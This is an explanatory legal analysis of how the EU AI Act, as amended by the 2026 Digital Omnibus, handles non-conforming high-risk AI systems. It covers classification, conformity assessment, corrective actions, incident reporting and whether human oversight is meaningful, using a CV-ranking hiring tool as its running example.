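# Remedies for non-conforming high-risk AI systems, and whether human oversight can be made meaningful

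## High-risk AI systems and the rules they must meet

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and sorts AI systems by the risk they pose. It bans nine practices, including social scoring, and places few requirements on most other systems. High-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers, fall between these two groups. Companies and public bodies may sell and use them only if the systems meet requirements on matters such as data quality, documentation and human oversight.

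When a high-risk AI system does not meet the rules, the people it assesses need to know whether someone has to repair it, take it out of use or pay for the harm. They also need to know whether human oversight gives a person real control over the result. Both answers depend on which systems the Act covers, who is responsible for them, and when the rules start to apply.

The running example is a retailer that buys a CV-ranking system from a software vendor. For each vacancy, the system reads the applications, then scores and ranks the applicants. A recruiter on the retailer's staff looks at the ranked list and decides whom to interview. The vendor first sells the system in the EU in early 2028.

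### Two routes into the high-risk class

Article 6 of the AI Act contains the rules for classifying AI systems as high-risk. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows their wording since the EU amended the Act in July 2026.

The first route is through Annex I, which lists EU laws on products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk by this route if it meets two conditions. It must be a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the law must require a third party to assess the product before sale. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives the example of an AI safety component in robot-assisted surgery. Another example would be an AI system that halts a lift when it detects a fault.

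The 2026 amendment narrowed this route. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software that only makes a lift run more efficiently therefore stays outside the class, unless its failure would endanger someone. The amendment also moved machinery into Section B of Annex I, which already covered cars, trains and aircraft. For Section B products, the EU writes AI requirements into the sector's own law, and very little of the AI Act applies directly.

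The second route depends on how the system is used. Annex III lists particular uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Point 4(a) covers systems that analyse and filter job applications or evaluate candidates, such as the retailer's. Point 5(b) covers systems that evaluate a person's creditworthiness, but not those that detect financial fraud.

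An AI system listed in Annex III is exempt from high-risk status if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The exemption covers, among others, systems that perform a narrow procedural task or only prepare for a human assessment. However, a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, so a vendor of recruitment software could not claim the exemption by arguing that its ranking only prepares the recruiter's choice. EU data protection law defines profiling as the automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work, and scoring applicants from their CVs is a clear case of it.

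The exemption makes human control relevant to whether a system counts as high-risk in the first place. The legislators considered the risk low enough to lift the requirements altogether when a system only assists a person who makes the decision. Similarly, under Article 7, the Commission must take into account whether a human could override a system's decisions when it considers adding a use to Annex III. If people in that position tend to follow the output anyway, some systems are left out of the high-risk class because of a false assumption.

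### Provider and deployer

The Act divides responsibility mainly between the provider and the deployer. The provider is the organisation that builds an AI system, or commissions someone else to build it, and then supplies it to others or starts using it under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its authority. In the example, the vendor is the provider and the retailer is the deployer. The recruiter is the overseer, the person the retailer assigns to monitor the system and intervene where necessary. A company that builds a system for its own use is both provider and deployer.

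Most duties fall on the provider, who must ensure that the system meets the requirements and be able to prove this to an authority. Article 26 sets out the duties of the deployer, in this case the retailer. It must follow the vendor's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, monitor how the system runs, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. It must also tell applicants that it is using the system on them. Article 27 requires some deployers to assess the likely impact on fundamental rights before first use. This duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of credit-scoring and certain insurance systems, so it covers a bank that scores borrowers but not an ordinary retailer.

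Under Article 25, a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, makes a substantial modification to one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A substantial modification is a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose.

The last of these situations is likely to be common. Suppose the retailer buys no recruitment software and instead instructs a general-purpose chatbot to rank CVs. Whether this makes the retailer a provider depends on what the chatbot's maker intended, as shown by the maker's own materials. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system counts as high-risk if its maker presents it as suitable for almost anything without consistently excluding high-risk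 uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the rest of the marketing promotes them. On that reading, the chatbot's maker would often be the provider of a high-risk system. The guidelines are a non-binding draft, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the point.

### The requirements

Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act contains the requirements themselves, in seven articles:

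- Risk management (Article 9): the provider identifies foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduces them, and repeats the exercise throughout the system's life.
- Data (Article 10): the data for training and testing are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and the provider checks them for bias.
- Documentation (Article 11): before sale, the provider draws up a technical file that demonstrates compliance, and keeps it up to date.
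- Logging (Article 12): the system can record events automatically over its lifetime.
- Transparency (Article 13): the deployer receives clear instructions, including the system's purpose, accuracy and known limitations.
- Human oversight (Article 14): people can effectively oversee the system while it is in use.
- Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15): the system performs at an appropriate level throughout its life and withstands errors and attacks.

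If the vendor trained the system on a client's past hiring decisions, it must examine whether the system has learned to mark down women or older applicants. Its instructions must state the level of accuracy a recruiter can expect and, where appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups. The system's logs must help the retailer monitor the system.

The articles set no numerical thresholds. Accuracy must be "appropriate", data "sufficiently representative", and the risk that remains after all precautions "acceptable". The provider chooses the accuracy metrics and declares the results. The terms are deliberately vague because the same text has to cover both a surgical robot and a CV filter, but this makes it hard to tell from the Act alone whether a given system complies.

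### A model borrowed from product safety

The AI Act uses an established EU approach to product legislation called the New Legislative Framework, which also governs toys and lifts. The legislature sets general requirements and leaves the technical detail to standards, which the Commission asks the European standardisation organisations to write. A standard that one of these organisations adopts at the Commission's request is called a harmonised standard. Once the Commission has published the standard's reference in the Official Journal, a system that conforms to it is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. Providers may comply by other means, but must then document them. If the standards do not arrive or prove inadequate, the Commission may adopt "common specifications", which create the same presumption.

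Before sale, a high-risk system must undergo a conformity assessment to show that it meets the requirements. Some assessments involve a notified body, an independent organisation officially authorised to do the work, but the vendor of a CV-ranking system carries out the assessment itself. The vendor then signs an EU declaration of conformity, thereby taking responsibility for compliance, and attaches the CE marking, in digital form if it supplies the system digitally. Because the system comes under Annex III, the vendor must also enter it in an EU database.

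After a high-risk system is sold, the provider must collect information on how it works in use and act on what it learns. In each member state, a market surveillance authority checks systems on the market and can order corrective action. A substantially modified system must undergo a new assessment.

The model suits some of the seven requirements better than others. An engineer can test a system's logging before sale, much as she can test a lift's brake before the lift leaves the factory. Human oversight is harder to test in advance. The vendor can build and assess a screen that lets the recruiter reject a ranking, but whether she ever rejects one depends on her training, workload and manager. The retailer controls all three, and they matter only after the vendor has attached the CE marking. The Act deals with this by making the provider design the system for oversight and the deployer supply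 the people, so each holds only part of the evidence on whether oversight works.

### When the rules apply

None of the requirements binds anyone yet. The EU originally meant them to apply from 2 August 2026 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2027 to Annex I systems. A few weeks before the first of those dates it postponed both. The instrument was the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 and which the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) describes as the first substantive amendment to the Act. The new dates are:

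- 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use (Annex III);
- 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk as products or safety components (Annex I).

The regulation's recitals, its opening explanatory paragraphs, give the reasons. Standards were late, as were the common specifications and guidance that might have stood in for them, and member states had been slow to set up supervisory authorities. The general requirements existed, but the borrowed model had stalled at its second step, which was to supply the detail.

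The postponement covers the classification rules, the seven requirements and the duties of providers and deployers. It does not formally cover the articles on conformity assessment and CE marking, but these have little practical effect until the classification rules apply. The bans on prohibited practices are separate, and most have applied since February 2025.

### Systems already on the market

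Many employers already use software to sort CVs. Whether the Act will ever apply to those systems depends on Article 111(2). Under the EU's consolidated text, which Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market only if those systems undergo "significant changes in their designs" from the date of application onwards. The Commission's draft guidelines still give the cut-off as 2 August 2026, but the amended article refers to the date of application of Chapter III rather than a fixed date. That chapter has several application dates, but the sensible reading is that the cut-off is 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

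Private companies have no final deadline. An old system can stay in use indefinitely if its design does not change. Because the exclusion covers the whole Act apart from the prohibited practices, the duties to repair or recall a faulty system do not apply to it either. Other laws, such as those on discrimination and data protection, still apply.

The exclusion can also cover units sold after the deadline. According to recital 39 of the Omnibus, it depends on when the provider placed the first unit of a given "type and model" on the market. If the vendor in the example had sold its system to a single customer in November 2027, it could still sell the same system to new customers in 2029 without any assessment, as long as the design stayed the same. This gives vendors a reason to launch before the deadline.

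Judging how long software can count as unchanged is harder. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, states that older systems come under the requirements only if someone has "substantially modified" them. Article 111(2) uses different words, but Orrick's reading has some support in a recital to the original Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, which treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. But the Act defines a substantial modification as a change the provider did not plan for in the initial conformity assessment, and an old CV-ranking system has never had one. Vendors who update their software every few weeks will have to decide for themselves which update brings them under the Act, at least until an authority or a court disagrees.

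Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must take the necessary steps to comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design never changes. The article covers only high-risk systems, so Orrick's description of the deadline as covering "any type of AI system" intended for public authorities is too broad. The deadline appears in a paragraph on systems already on the market, so a new CV-ranking system that a city council buys in 2028 has to comply from the start. A separate rule gives components of the EU's own large-scale IT systems until 31 December 2030 if they were in place before 2 August 2027.

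## What counts as non-conformity and how it is found

A non-conformity is any failure of a high-risk AI system, or of its paperwork, to meet the AI Act's requirements. Examples range from an unsigned declaration to a ranking that marks down women because of flawed training data. Because these call for very different responses, the Act distinguishes five findings that a market surveillance authority can make about a system. Four are non-conformities, and the other is that a system meets every requirement but is still harmful.

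### The five findings

A formal defect is a fault in the markings or paperwork. The European Commission's *Article 83*, the text of that provision on the Commission's AI Act website, lists seven:

- a CE marking that breaks the rules on how to affix it;
- no CE marking;
- no EU declaration of conformity;
- an incorrect declaration;
- no entry in the EU database;
- no authorised representative, where a provider from outside the EU needs one;
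- no available technical documentation.

If the vendor starts selling its CV-ranking system without a declaration of conformity, that is a formal defect, even if the rankings are excellent. The authority can establish this without testing the software. It then sets the vendor a deadline to fix it and takes stronger measures only if the defect persists. Some formal defects are more worrying than others. A badly placed CE marking harms nobody, but if the technical documentation is missing, the authority cannot tell whether the vendor ever tested for bias.

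A substantive failure is a breach of one of the seven requirements in Articles 9 to 15. For example, the CV-ranking system might fail to log part of its operation, or its instructions might give an accuracy figure from an older version. The rankings may still be sound, and the failure may not have harmed any applicant. The AI Act has no separate procedure for a substantive failure that endangers nobody. The provider must still correct it, and an authority can order the correction under Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general regulation on market surveillance.

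Article 79 deals with non-compliant systems that present a risk, as defined in the same general regulation. A product presents a risk if it could harm protected interests more than is reasonable and acceptable, given its intended purpose and foreseeable use. For AI systems, these interests are health, safety and fundamental rights. Suppose the vendor trained its system on a client's past hiring decisions without checking them for bias, and the system now ranks women below equally qualified men. The vendor has breached Article 10, on data, and the breach threatens the applicants' right to non-discrimination.

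A system can comply with the Act and still present a risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 82*, an authority can reach this conclusion only after evaluating the system under Article 79 and consulting the national body that protects the fundamental rights concerned. Suppose most large retailers in a country buy the same CV-ranking system. An error rate acceptable for one employer could then shut the same applicants out of jobs at all of them, even though the vendor has complied with the Act. The authority can order the "relevant operator", which may be the vendor or the retailer, to remove the risk.

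The remaining finding is that a provider wrongly classed its system as not high-risk. Providers decide for themselves whether an Annex III system qualifies for the exemption for systems that pose no significant risk. Article 80, as reproduced in Springlex's *Article 80 Procedure for dealing with AI systems*, lets an authority re-examine that decision if it has sufficient reason to doubt it. The CV-ranking system cannot qualify because it profiles applicants, even though a recruiter reviews every list. According to a summary on the legal website Mondaq, the Commission's draft classification guidelines treat human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems, so having it does not change a system's classification. Splitting the product into several small tools would not change it either, because the draft guidelines assess systems with a joint output as a whole. A provider that misclassifies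 its system to avoid the requirements faces a fine.

Authorities may use the EU database to look for misclassified systems, since exempt systems have to appear there too. The Digital Omnibus made this search harder by removing the summary of the provider's reasons for claiming the exemption and the list of member states where the system is on sale. The entry still names the legal ground for the exemption. The provider must still write down its full assessment before sale, but an authority now has to request it.

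The findings can overlap. A vendor that wrongly claims the exemption will usually also lack a declaration of conformity, and may never have checked its data. An authority cannot always know at the outset which finding it will make. It opens an evaluation under Article 79 because it suspects a risk, and the compliance check then shows whether Article 79 or Article 82 applies.

### Who checks a system before sale

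The conformity assessment is supposed to catch shortcomings before a system goes on the market, and authorities normally get involved afterwards. The European Commission's *Article 43* specifies who carries out the assessment for each kind of system, and the Omnibus has since amended the paragraph on products.

| System | Assessor | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics, such as CV ranking and credit scoring | The provider | Annex VI |
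| Biometric systems whose provider fully applies harmonised standards or common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses | Annex VI or Annex VII |
| Other biometric systems | A notified body | Annex VII |
| Products and safety components under Section A of Annex I | Depends on the product's own law, often a notified body | The sector's procedure, with AI checks added |

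Annex VI is an internal control procedure, so no outsider has to approve the result. The vendor first verifies that its quality management system, the internal rules and procedures by which it designs, tests, documents and monitors its products, meets Article 17. It then checks its technical documentation against the seven requirements. Finally, it checks that its design process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match the documentation.

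Under Annex VII, a notified body audits the quality management system and examines the technical documentation. It can obtain access to the training and test data, and can run its own tests if it is not satisfied with the provider's. As a last resort, it can examine the trained model. If the training data do not meet the requirements, the provider has to retrain the system before applying again. After issuing a certificate, the notified body carries out periodic audits. When police, immigration or asylum authorities are to use a biometric system, the market surveillance authority takes the place of the notified body.

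For products in Section A of Annex I, such as lifts and medical devices, the provider follows the assessment procedure in the product's own law, and the assessment must also cover the AI Act's requirements. Some of these laws let a manufacturer skip the outside assessment if it has applied harmonised standards. A manufacturer whose product contains a high-risk AI system may do so only if it has also applied standards or common specifications that cover all seven of the AI Act's requirements.

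### The presumption of conformity and the missing standards

A provider that has followed a harmonised standard is presumed to conform, so an authority that doubts the system must show either that the provider departed from the standard or that the standard falls short of the Act. The presumption can be rebutted because Article 79 lists shortcomings in standards as a possible cause of non-compliance. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that the Commission reviews whether a standard accurately reflects the Act before citing it in the Official Journal.

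The standards are well behind schedule. According to *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2026), by Tristan Marcelin of the European Parliament's research service, the Commission asked the standardisation organisations CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to deliver by April 2025. They missed that date, and the Commission issued a revised request in mid-2025. Marcelin gives the new deadline as August 2025, but a presentation published by the Council of the EU gives August 2026. CEN and CENELEC missed both dates for most of the standards.

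To catch up, CEN and CENELEC took the unusual step in October 2025 of letting a draft standard skip the usual formal vote if it does well in the public enquiry (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). Comments from the enquiry then have to wait for the next version of the standard. This saves time, but it means a standard can give providers a presumption of conformity while known objections to it remain unanswered.

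So far the presumption is available for one standard, EN 18286, on quality management systems. Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulatory changes, dates the standard's adoption to 12 July 2026 and its citation in the Official Journal to 14 October 2026. EN 18286 supports Article 17, which concerns how the provider runs its business and is not among the seven requirements for the system itself. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026) therefore exaggerates in announcing that the standard "changes everything". A vendor that follows the standard can presume that its procedures are in order, but gains no presumption about its data, its accuracy or the recruiter's ability to oversee the ranking.

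The other standards were still in development in October 2026. One of the more advanced is prEN 18282, on cybersecurity. It reached the enquiry stage in May 2026, and publication is planned for January 2027, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*. After publication, the Commission still has to review and cite the standard before it has any legal effect.

There is also a dispute about how CEN and CENELEC write the standards. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make their work more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Transparency matters more for AI standards than for lift standards because an AI standard may determine how much bias is tolerable in a hiring tool, which is a political question as much as a technical one.

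If no standards or common specifications are available, the provider of a biometric system must go to a notified body for assessment, while the vendor of a CV-ranking system assesses its own product whether or not they are available. If the standards are still missing in early 2028, the vendor will choose its own way of measuring the product against open-ended requirements.

### The dispute over self-assessment

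The legislators chose self-assessment deliberately. In recital 125 of the Act, they explained that they were limiting outside assessment, "at least in an initial phase", because professional certifiers had experience with product safety, whereas systems such as hiring tools posed different kinds of risk. Notified bodies for AI are still being set up, and sending them every hiring, education and credit-scoring system in 2027 would probably create a long queue.

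Cost and speed also favour self-assessment. A notified body charges for its work, and small vendors are least able to afford the fees. Every substantial modification needs a new assessment, so a vendor that often makes major changes to its ranking model would repeatedly have to wait for the notified body. The vendor also knows its system best, because it has the training data, the test results and the engineers who made the design choices. An outside assessor would need weeks to learn the system.

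However, the provider also has the most to gain from a favourable result. It chooses the accuracy metrics, decides which remaining risks are acceptable and then certifies that its own choices were adequate. The vaguer the requirement, the less likely the provider is to find its own system non-conforming. Outside assessment does not entirely remove this problem, because providers choose and pay their notified bodies. But a notified body must answer for its judgement to the authority that designated it, and can lose its designation.

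Four staff members of the German Accreditation Body, which vouches for the competence of certifiers, make a more specific criticism. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) matched every assessment procedure in the Act and in the Section A product laws with the systems it applies to. They then looked at whether each procedure examines the organisation behind the system as well as the system itself, and whether checks continue after sale. They argue that both matter for AI because a system that keeps learning can deteriorate after an inspection, and an opaque model's behaviour is hard to predict from a single examination.

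Annex VII does well on both counts. Annex VI does not, because the provider examines its own organisation only once and the procedure includes no later surveillance. This could matter for the CV-ranking system if it keeps learning from data on whom the retailer's recruiters interview. If recruiters mostly interview the people at the top of the list, the system is learning from its own earlier rankings, and a small initial bias can grow. Under the Act, learning that the provider planned for and documented is not a substantial modification, so the growing bias need not trigger a new assessment. The vendor must still monitor the system after sale, but under Annex VI no outsider regularly checks that it does.

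Much of the article concerns products, for which the law has since changed. Jacobs and colleagues objected that some product procedures assess a sample of the product but ignore the manufacturer's quality management. They also warned that under the Commission's proposal for the Omnibus, some products could pass on an assessment of quality management alone, without any test of the AI system. The final regulation avoids both problems, because the amended Article 43(3) adds the audit of the quality management system and later surveillance while keeping the examination of the documentation and the power to test.

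Jacobs and colleagues' objection to the classification of products still stands. A safety component is high-risk only if the law governing the product requires an outside assessment, and most of those laws predate the AI Act. EU law on medical devices waives the outside assessment for most custom-made devices, including custom-made diagnostic software whose errors could kill a patient. AI in such a device is therefore not classed as high-risk, and none of the seven requirements applies to it. They think the legislators probably did not intend this.

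Their analysis is limited to the text of the procedures, with no record of failures to draw on, because no provider has yet had to complete an Annex VI assessment. They also work for a body that accredits certifiers, although they write in their own name, so their preference for outside assessment is not entirely disinterested. Even so, their point about surveillance is hard to rebut. The arguments from cost and speed apply mainly to outside approval before each release, and are much weaker against an occasional audit of whether the vendor monitors its system as promised.

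The Commission could introduce such audits without new legislation. Article 43(6) empowers it to apply Annex VII "or parts thereof" to the Annex III systems that providers now assess themselves. The Commission must consider how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. It could, for example, require periodic audits of hiring tools without applying the rest of Annex VII to them.

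For human oversight, what can be checked before sale may matter more than who does the checking. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) translates the Act's requirements into concrete checks and divides them into controls, which review procedures and safeguards, and tests, which measure how a system behaves. Five of the seven checks for technical robustness are tests. All seven checks for human agency and oversight are controls, such as confirming that a person can take over from the system at any time, and none measures whether a recruiter notices the rankings she should reject.

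### When is an error gap a non-conformity?

The requirements contain almost no numerical thresholds, which makes it hard to decide whether a difference in error rates between groups counts as non-conformity. Suppose the vendor tests its system on the CVs of 1,000 women and 1,000 men, all of whom experienced recruiters consider qualified. The system wrongly leaves 180 of the women and 120 of the men off the shortlist.

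How large this gap looks depends on the measure. Qualified women are 1.5 times as likely as qualified men to be left out, yet the system shortlists 82% of qualified women and 88% of qualified men, a ratio of 0.93. Under the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb that US regulators apply to selection rates, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination, so this system would pass. The AI Act sets no such threshold. If the share of qualified applicants differs between groups, an imperfect system generally cannot equalise both its error rates and the reliability of its scores across those groups. A vendor can therefore often find some measure by which its system treats the groups equally.

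The size of the test also matters, because a gap of six percentage points is very unlikely to be due to chance with 1,000 people in each group but could easily be with 100. A vendor that tests on few CVs may honestly report that it found no clear difference, and the authority would then have to ask whether the test data were adequate.

In several versions of this case, the Act gives a fairly clear answer whatever the size of the gap:

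- If the vendor never looked for a difference between women and men, it has breached Article 10, which requires it to examine its data for biases that could lead to discrimination.
- If it found the gap and took no steps to reduce it, it has probably breached Article 10 as well, and Article 9 on risk management.
- If it found the gap and left it out of the instructions, it has probably breached Article 13, because a retailer needs that information to use the system responsibly.

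To check for bias by ethnic origin or disability, the vendor may need sensitive data that CVs rarely contain. Article 4a, which the Omnibus added, allows providers to process such data under strict conditions if other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough to detect and correct the bias. The article also allows the retailer to do this but does not require it.

The case is hard when the vendor has measured the gap, reduced it, disclosed what remained and documented why it considers that acceptable. An authority would then have to argue that the accuracy is not "appropriate" or the remaining risk not "acceptable". Buscemi and colleagues consider many of the Act's provisions inherently dependent on context, and two authorities could reasonably disagree about the same six points.

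Under EU discrimination law, an apparently neutral practice that puts one sex at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. This test has no numerical threshold either, but it directs attention to the alternatives. The vendor would struggle to show that the gap was necessary if halving it would have caused little loss of accuracy. Its case would be far stronger if every known method of closing the gap made the rankings much worse for everyone. An authority could interpret "acceptable" in Article 9 the same way, although no court has yet confirmed that reading.

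If the authority accepts the vendor's case on every requirement, it can still find under Article 82 that the compliant system presents a risk. It would then have to show that the risk goes beyond what is reasonable and acceptable, which is much the same judgement it made when assessing compliance.

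## What must be done once a shortcoming is found

If a shortcoming is found before sale, the provider must keep the system off the market until it has fixed the problem. After sale, other organisations (the deployers) are already using the system to make decisions, so the provider must also warn them and may have to stop them from using it. The deployers then have duties of their own.

### Before sale

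Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body that finds a system does not meet the requirements must refuse to certify it and give detailed reasons. If the provider has to retrain the system because of its training data, the refusal must explain what was wrong with the data.

The provider cannot easily take a rejected system to a more lenient notified body. It has to declare in writing that it has not lodged the same application elsewhere, and under Article 45 notified bodies must tell each other which certificates they have refused, suspended or withdrawn.

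The European Commission's *Article 44* limits certificates to four years for Annex III systems and five years for Annex I systems, after which the provider needs a reassessment to extend them. If the notified body finds in the meantime that the system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, unless the provider corrects the fault by a deadline the body sets. The response must be proportionate, so if a face-recognition system makes too many errors outdoors, the body might restrict its certificate to indoor use. Providers must be able to appeal, but Article 44 does not specify who hears the appeal or whether a suspension stays in force during it.

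None of this applies to the vendor of the CV-ranking system, which assesses its own product. If its checks show that the system falls short, the vendor must not sign the declaration of conformity and has to delay the launch on its own initiative, even if it has promised customers a date. No outside body refuses approval, and no other assessor is told of the failure. As a safeguard, the technical documentation must contain the test logs and all test reports, dated and signed, so an authority that later asks for the file should still find any failed test there.

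### The provider's four responses after sale

Once a system is on the market, the European Commission's *Article 20* requires the provider to act as soon as it considers, or has reason to consider, that the system does not conform. The vendor therefore cannot wait for proof or for an order from an authority. It must immediately take whichever of four corrective actions is appropriate:

- Bring the system into conformity. The vendor repairs whatever falls short, for example by correcting an outdated accuracy figure in the instructions or retraining the system on better data. Repair alone is enough if nobody is likely to suffer harm before it is finished.
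- Withdraw it. The vendor stops the system in the supply chain from reaching new customers. This fits a fault that the vendor has not yet been able to fix, but it does nothing about the retailers that already have the system.
- Disable it. The vendor switches the system off, for example by blocking access to it. This fits a fault that could harm applicants while the vendor is still looking for the cause.
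- Recall it. The vendor gets the system back from the retailers or has them take it out of service. This fits a dangerous fault that the vendor cannot repair, or cannot repair soon.

The legal categories overlap because the definition of a recall in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text includes disabling a system already supplied to deployers. In practice, the difference depends on where the software runs. A vendor that hosts the system on its own servers can shut out every retailer within minutes, but it needs the retailers' cooperation if they have installed the system on their own computers.

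The provider can combine these responses. If the vendor discovers that its system marks down women, it might stop selling it, disable it for existing customers, retrain and retest it, and then restore access. Article 20 lets the provider choose, and its only criteria are what is "necessary" and "appropriate". An authority that disagrees can order something stricter.

All four responses deal with future use. Recalling a faulty lift brake prevents future accidents, and most earlier passengers were unharmed. But by the time a biased ranking system is recalled, it has already done harm each time a recruiter relied on it. Article 20 does not require the vendor or the retailer to reopen past rejections or even to tell the applicants. By contrast, if police put a high-risk system into service in an emergency and an authority then refuses permission, the Act requires them to discard all its outputs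 immediately. No such rule covers job applicants, who have to bring their own claims.

### Who must be told

For every non-conformity, the vendor must inform any distributors and, where applicable, the deployers, the importers and its authorised representative. It must inform the market surveillance authority only if the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. In that case it must also immediately investigate the causes, together with the deployer if a deployer reported the problem, and inform any notified body that certified the system. The European Commission's summary above the text of Article 20 leaves out the risk condition and gives the impression that authorities are told of every non-conformity.

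The condition spares authorities a stream of reports about misprinted instructions. But the vendor makes the initial decision about whether a fault is serious enough to count as a risk. If it treats a small bias as a technical defect, repairs it and informs its customers, the authority may never find out. If several vendors had reported similar faults, the authority might have recognised a problem common to the whole industry.

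Article 20 applies only in part to a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk. The provider must investigate and inform, because the risk triggers that duty. But the duty to take corrective action depends on non-conformity, so on a literal reading the provider may wait until an authority orders it to act.

### The deployer's duty to stop

The retailer may notice a problem before the vendor does, because it sees the real applicants. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to monitor the system using the vendor's instructions. If the retailer has reason to think the system may present a risk even when its staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and, without undue delay, inform the vendor or distributor and the market surveillance authority. A bank that scores borrowers meets its monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in financial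 services law.

This duty is stricter than the vendor's in one respect. The vendor can choose among four responses, but the retailer has to stop using the system as soon as it has reason to suspect a risk. Article 26 has no rule on when the retailer may resume use. The sensible reading is that it may do so once the vendor has repaired the system or shown that the suspicion was wrong.

Suspension is expensive for the retailer, whose recruiters would have to read every application themselves. A retailer that never looks for bias is unlikely to find a reason to suspend, so the duty gives it some incentive not to look.

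Even a careful recruiter could easily miss the problem. In the earlier example, the system wrongly left out 18% of qualified women and 12% of qualified men, but for a single vacancy with ten qualified women, that gap amounts to less than one person. The retailer could detect the pattern only by combining its records from many vacancies. It monitors the system using the vendor's instructions, so it may not make this comparison unless those instructions require it.

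### Monitoring and serious incidents

The vendor is better placed to see the pattern, because it can combine data from all its customers. Article 72 requires every provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime and to check that it still complies. The aim, according to Recital 155 (reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IX*), is to let providers correct faults in time, particularly in systems that keep learning after sale. But the vendor depends on its customers for some of the most useful data. It knows how its system ranked each applicant, but only the retailer knows whom the recruiter interviewed and hired.

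The provider must set out its approach in a monitoring plan, which forms part of the technical documentation. The Commission was supposed to adopt a binding template for these plans by 2 February 2026. The Digital Omnibus replaced this with guidance, including a template, due by 2 September 2027. If the Commission meets that date, providers will have three months to use the guidance before the rules for Annex III systems start to apply.

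Article 73 adds a duty to report serious incidents to the authority of the member state where they occurred. A serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

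In the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), the stated purposes include giving authorities an early warning of harmful patterns and making providers accountable. The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and in any case by these deadlines:

| Type of incident | Latest time to report after becoming aware of it |
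|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement (broadly, one that harms people in several member states) | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

If the full facts are not yet available, the provider can submit an incomplete report and complete it later. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. If the incident concerns fundamental rights, the authority must also inform the national bodies that protect them. A retailer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, and then the authority and any importer or distributor. If it cannot reach the provider, it takes over the provider's reporting duties. According to *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, an account of the draft guidance by the law firm Freshfields, a provider counts as unreachable after 24 hours without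 an answer.

The rules are easier to apply to a surgical robot than to hiring software. An injury happens at a particular moment, and someone usually notices it. Discrimination by a CV-ranking system is a serious incident only if it breaches a legal obligation, such as the ban on sex discrimination, and the evidence may build up over months. The vendor could argue that it was not "aware" of an incident until its lawyers confirmed a breach. That reading would let a vendor postpone its deadline by postponing the legal advice, so authorities have good reason to reject it. The two-day deadline may also apply to a vendor with customers in several countries.

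After an incident, the provider has to investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authorities, its investigation must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. Retraining the model straight away could also destroy evidence needed for that inquiry. The provider can repair the system and still preserve the evidence by keeping a copy of the faulty version and its logs, and reporting the incident before it starts the repair.

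Some providers report incidents to the Commission's AI Office instead, because the Omnibus put it in charge of most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. For example, a chatbot's maker would report there if it counts as the provider of a CV-ranking system built on its own model.

The reporting duty has formally applied since 2 August 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Article 73*), but like the articles on conformity assessment, it has little practical effect yet.

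### When a repair needs a new assessment

An unforeseen change that affects an AI system's compliance is a substantial modification, which requires a new conformity assessment. Read literally, this rule covers many successful repairs. For example, if the vendor's system breached Article 10 on data and meets it after retraining, the retraining has affected compliance.

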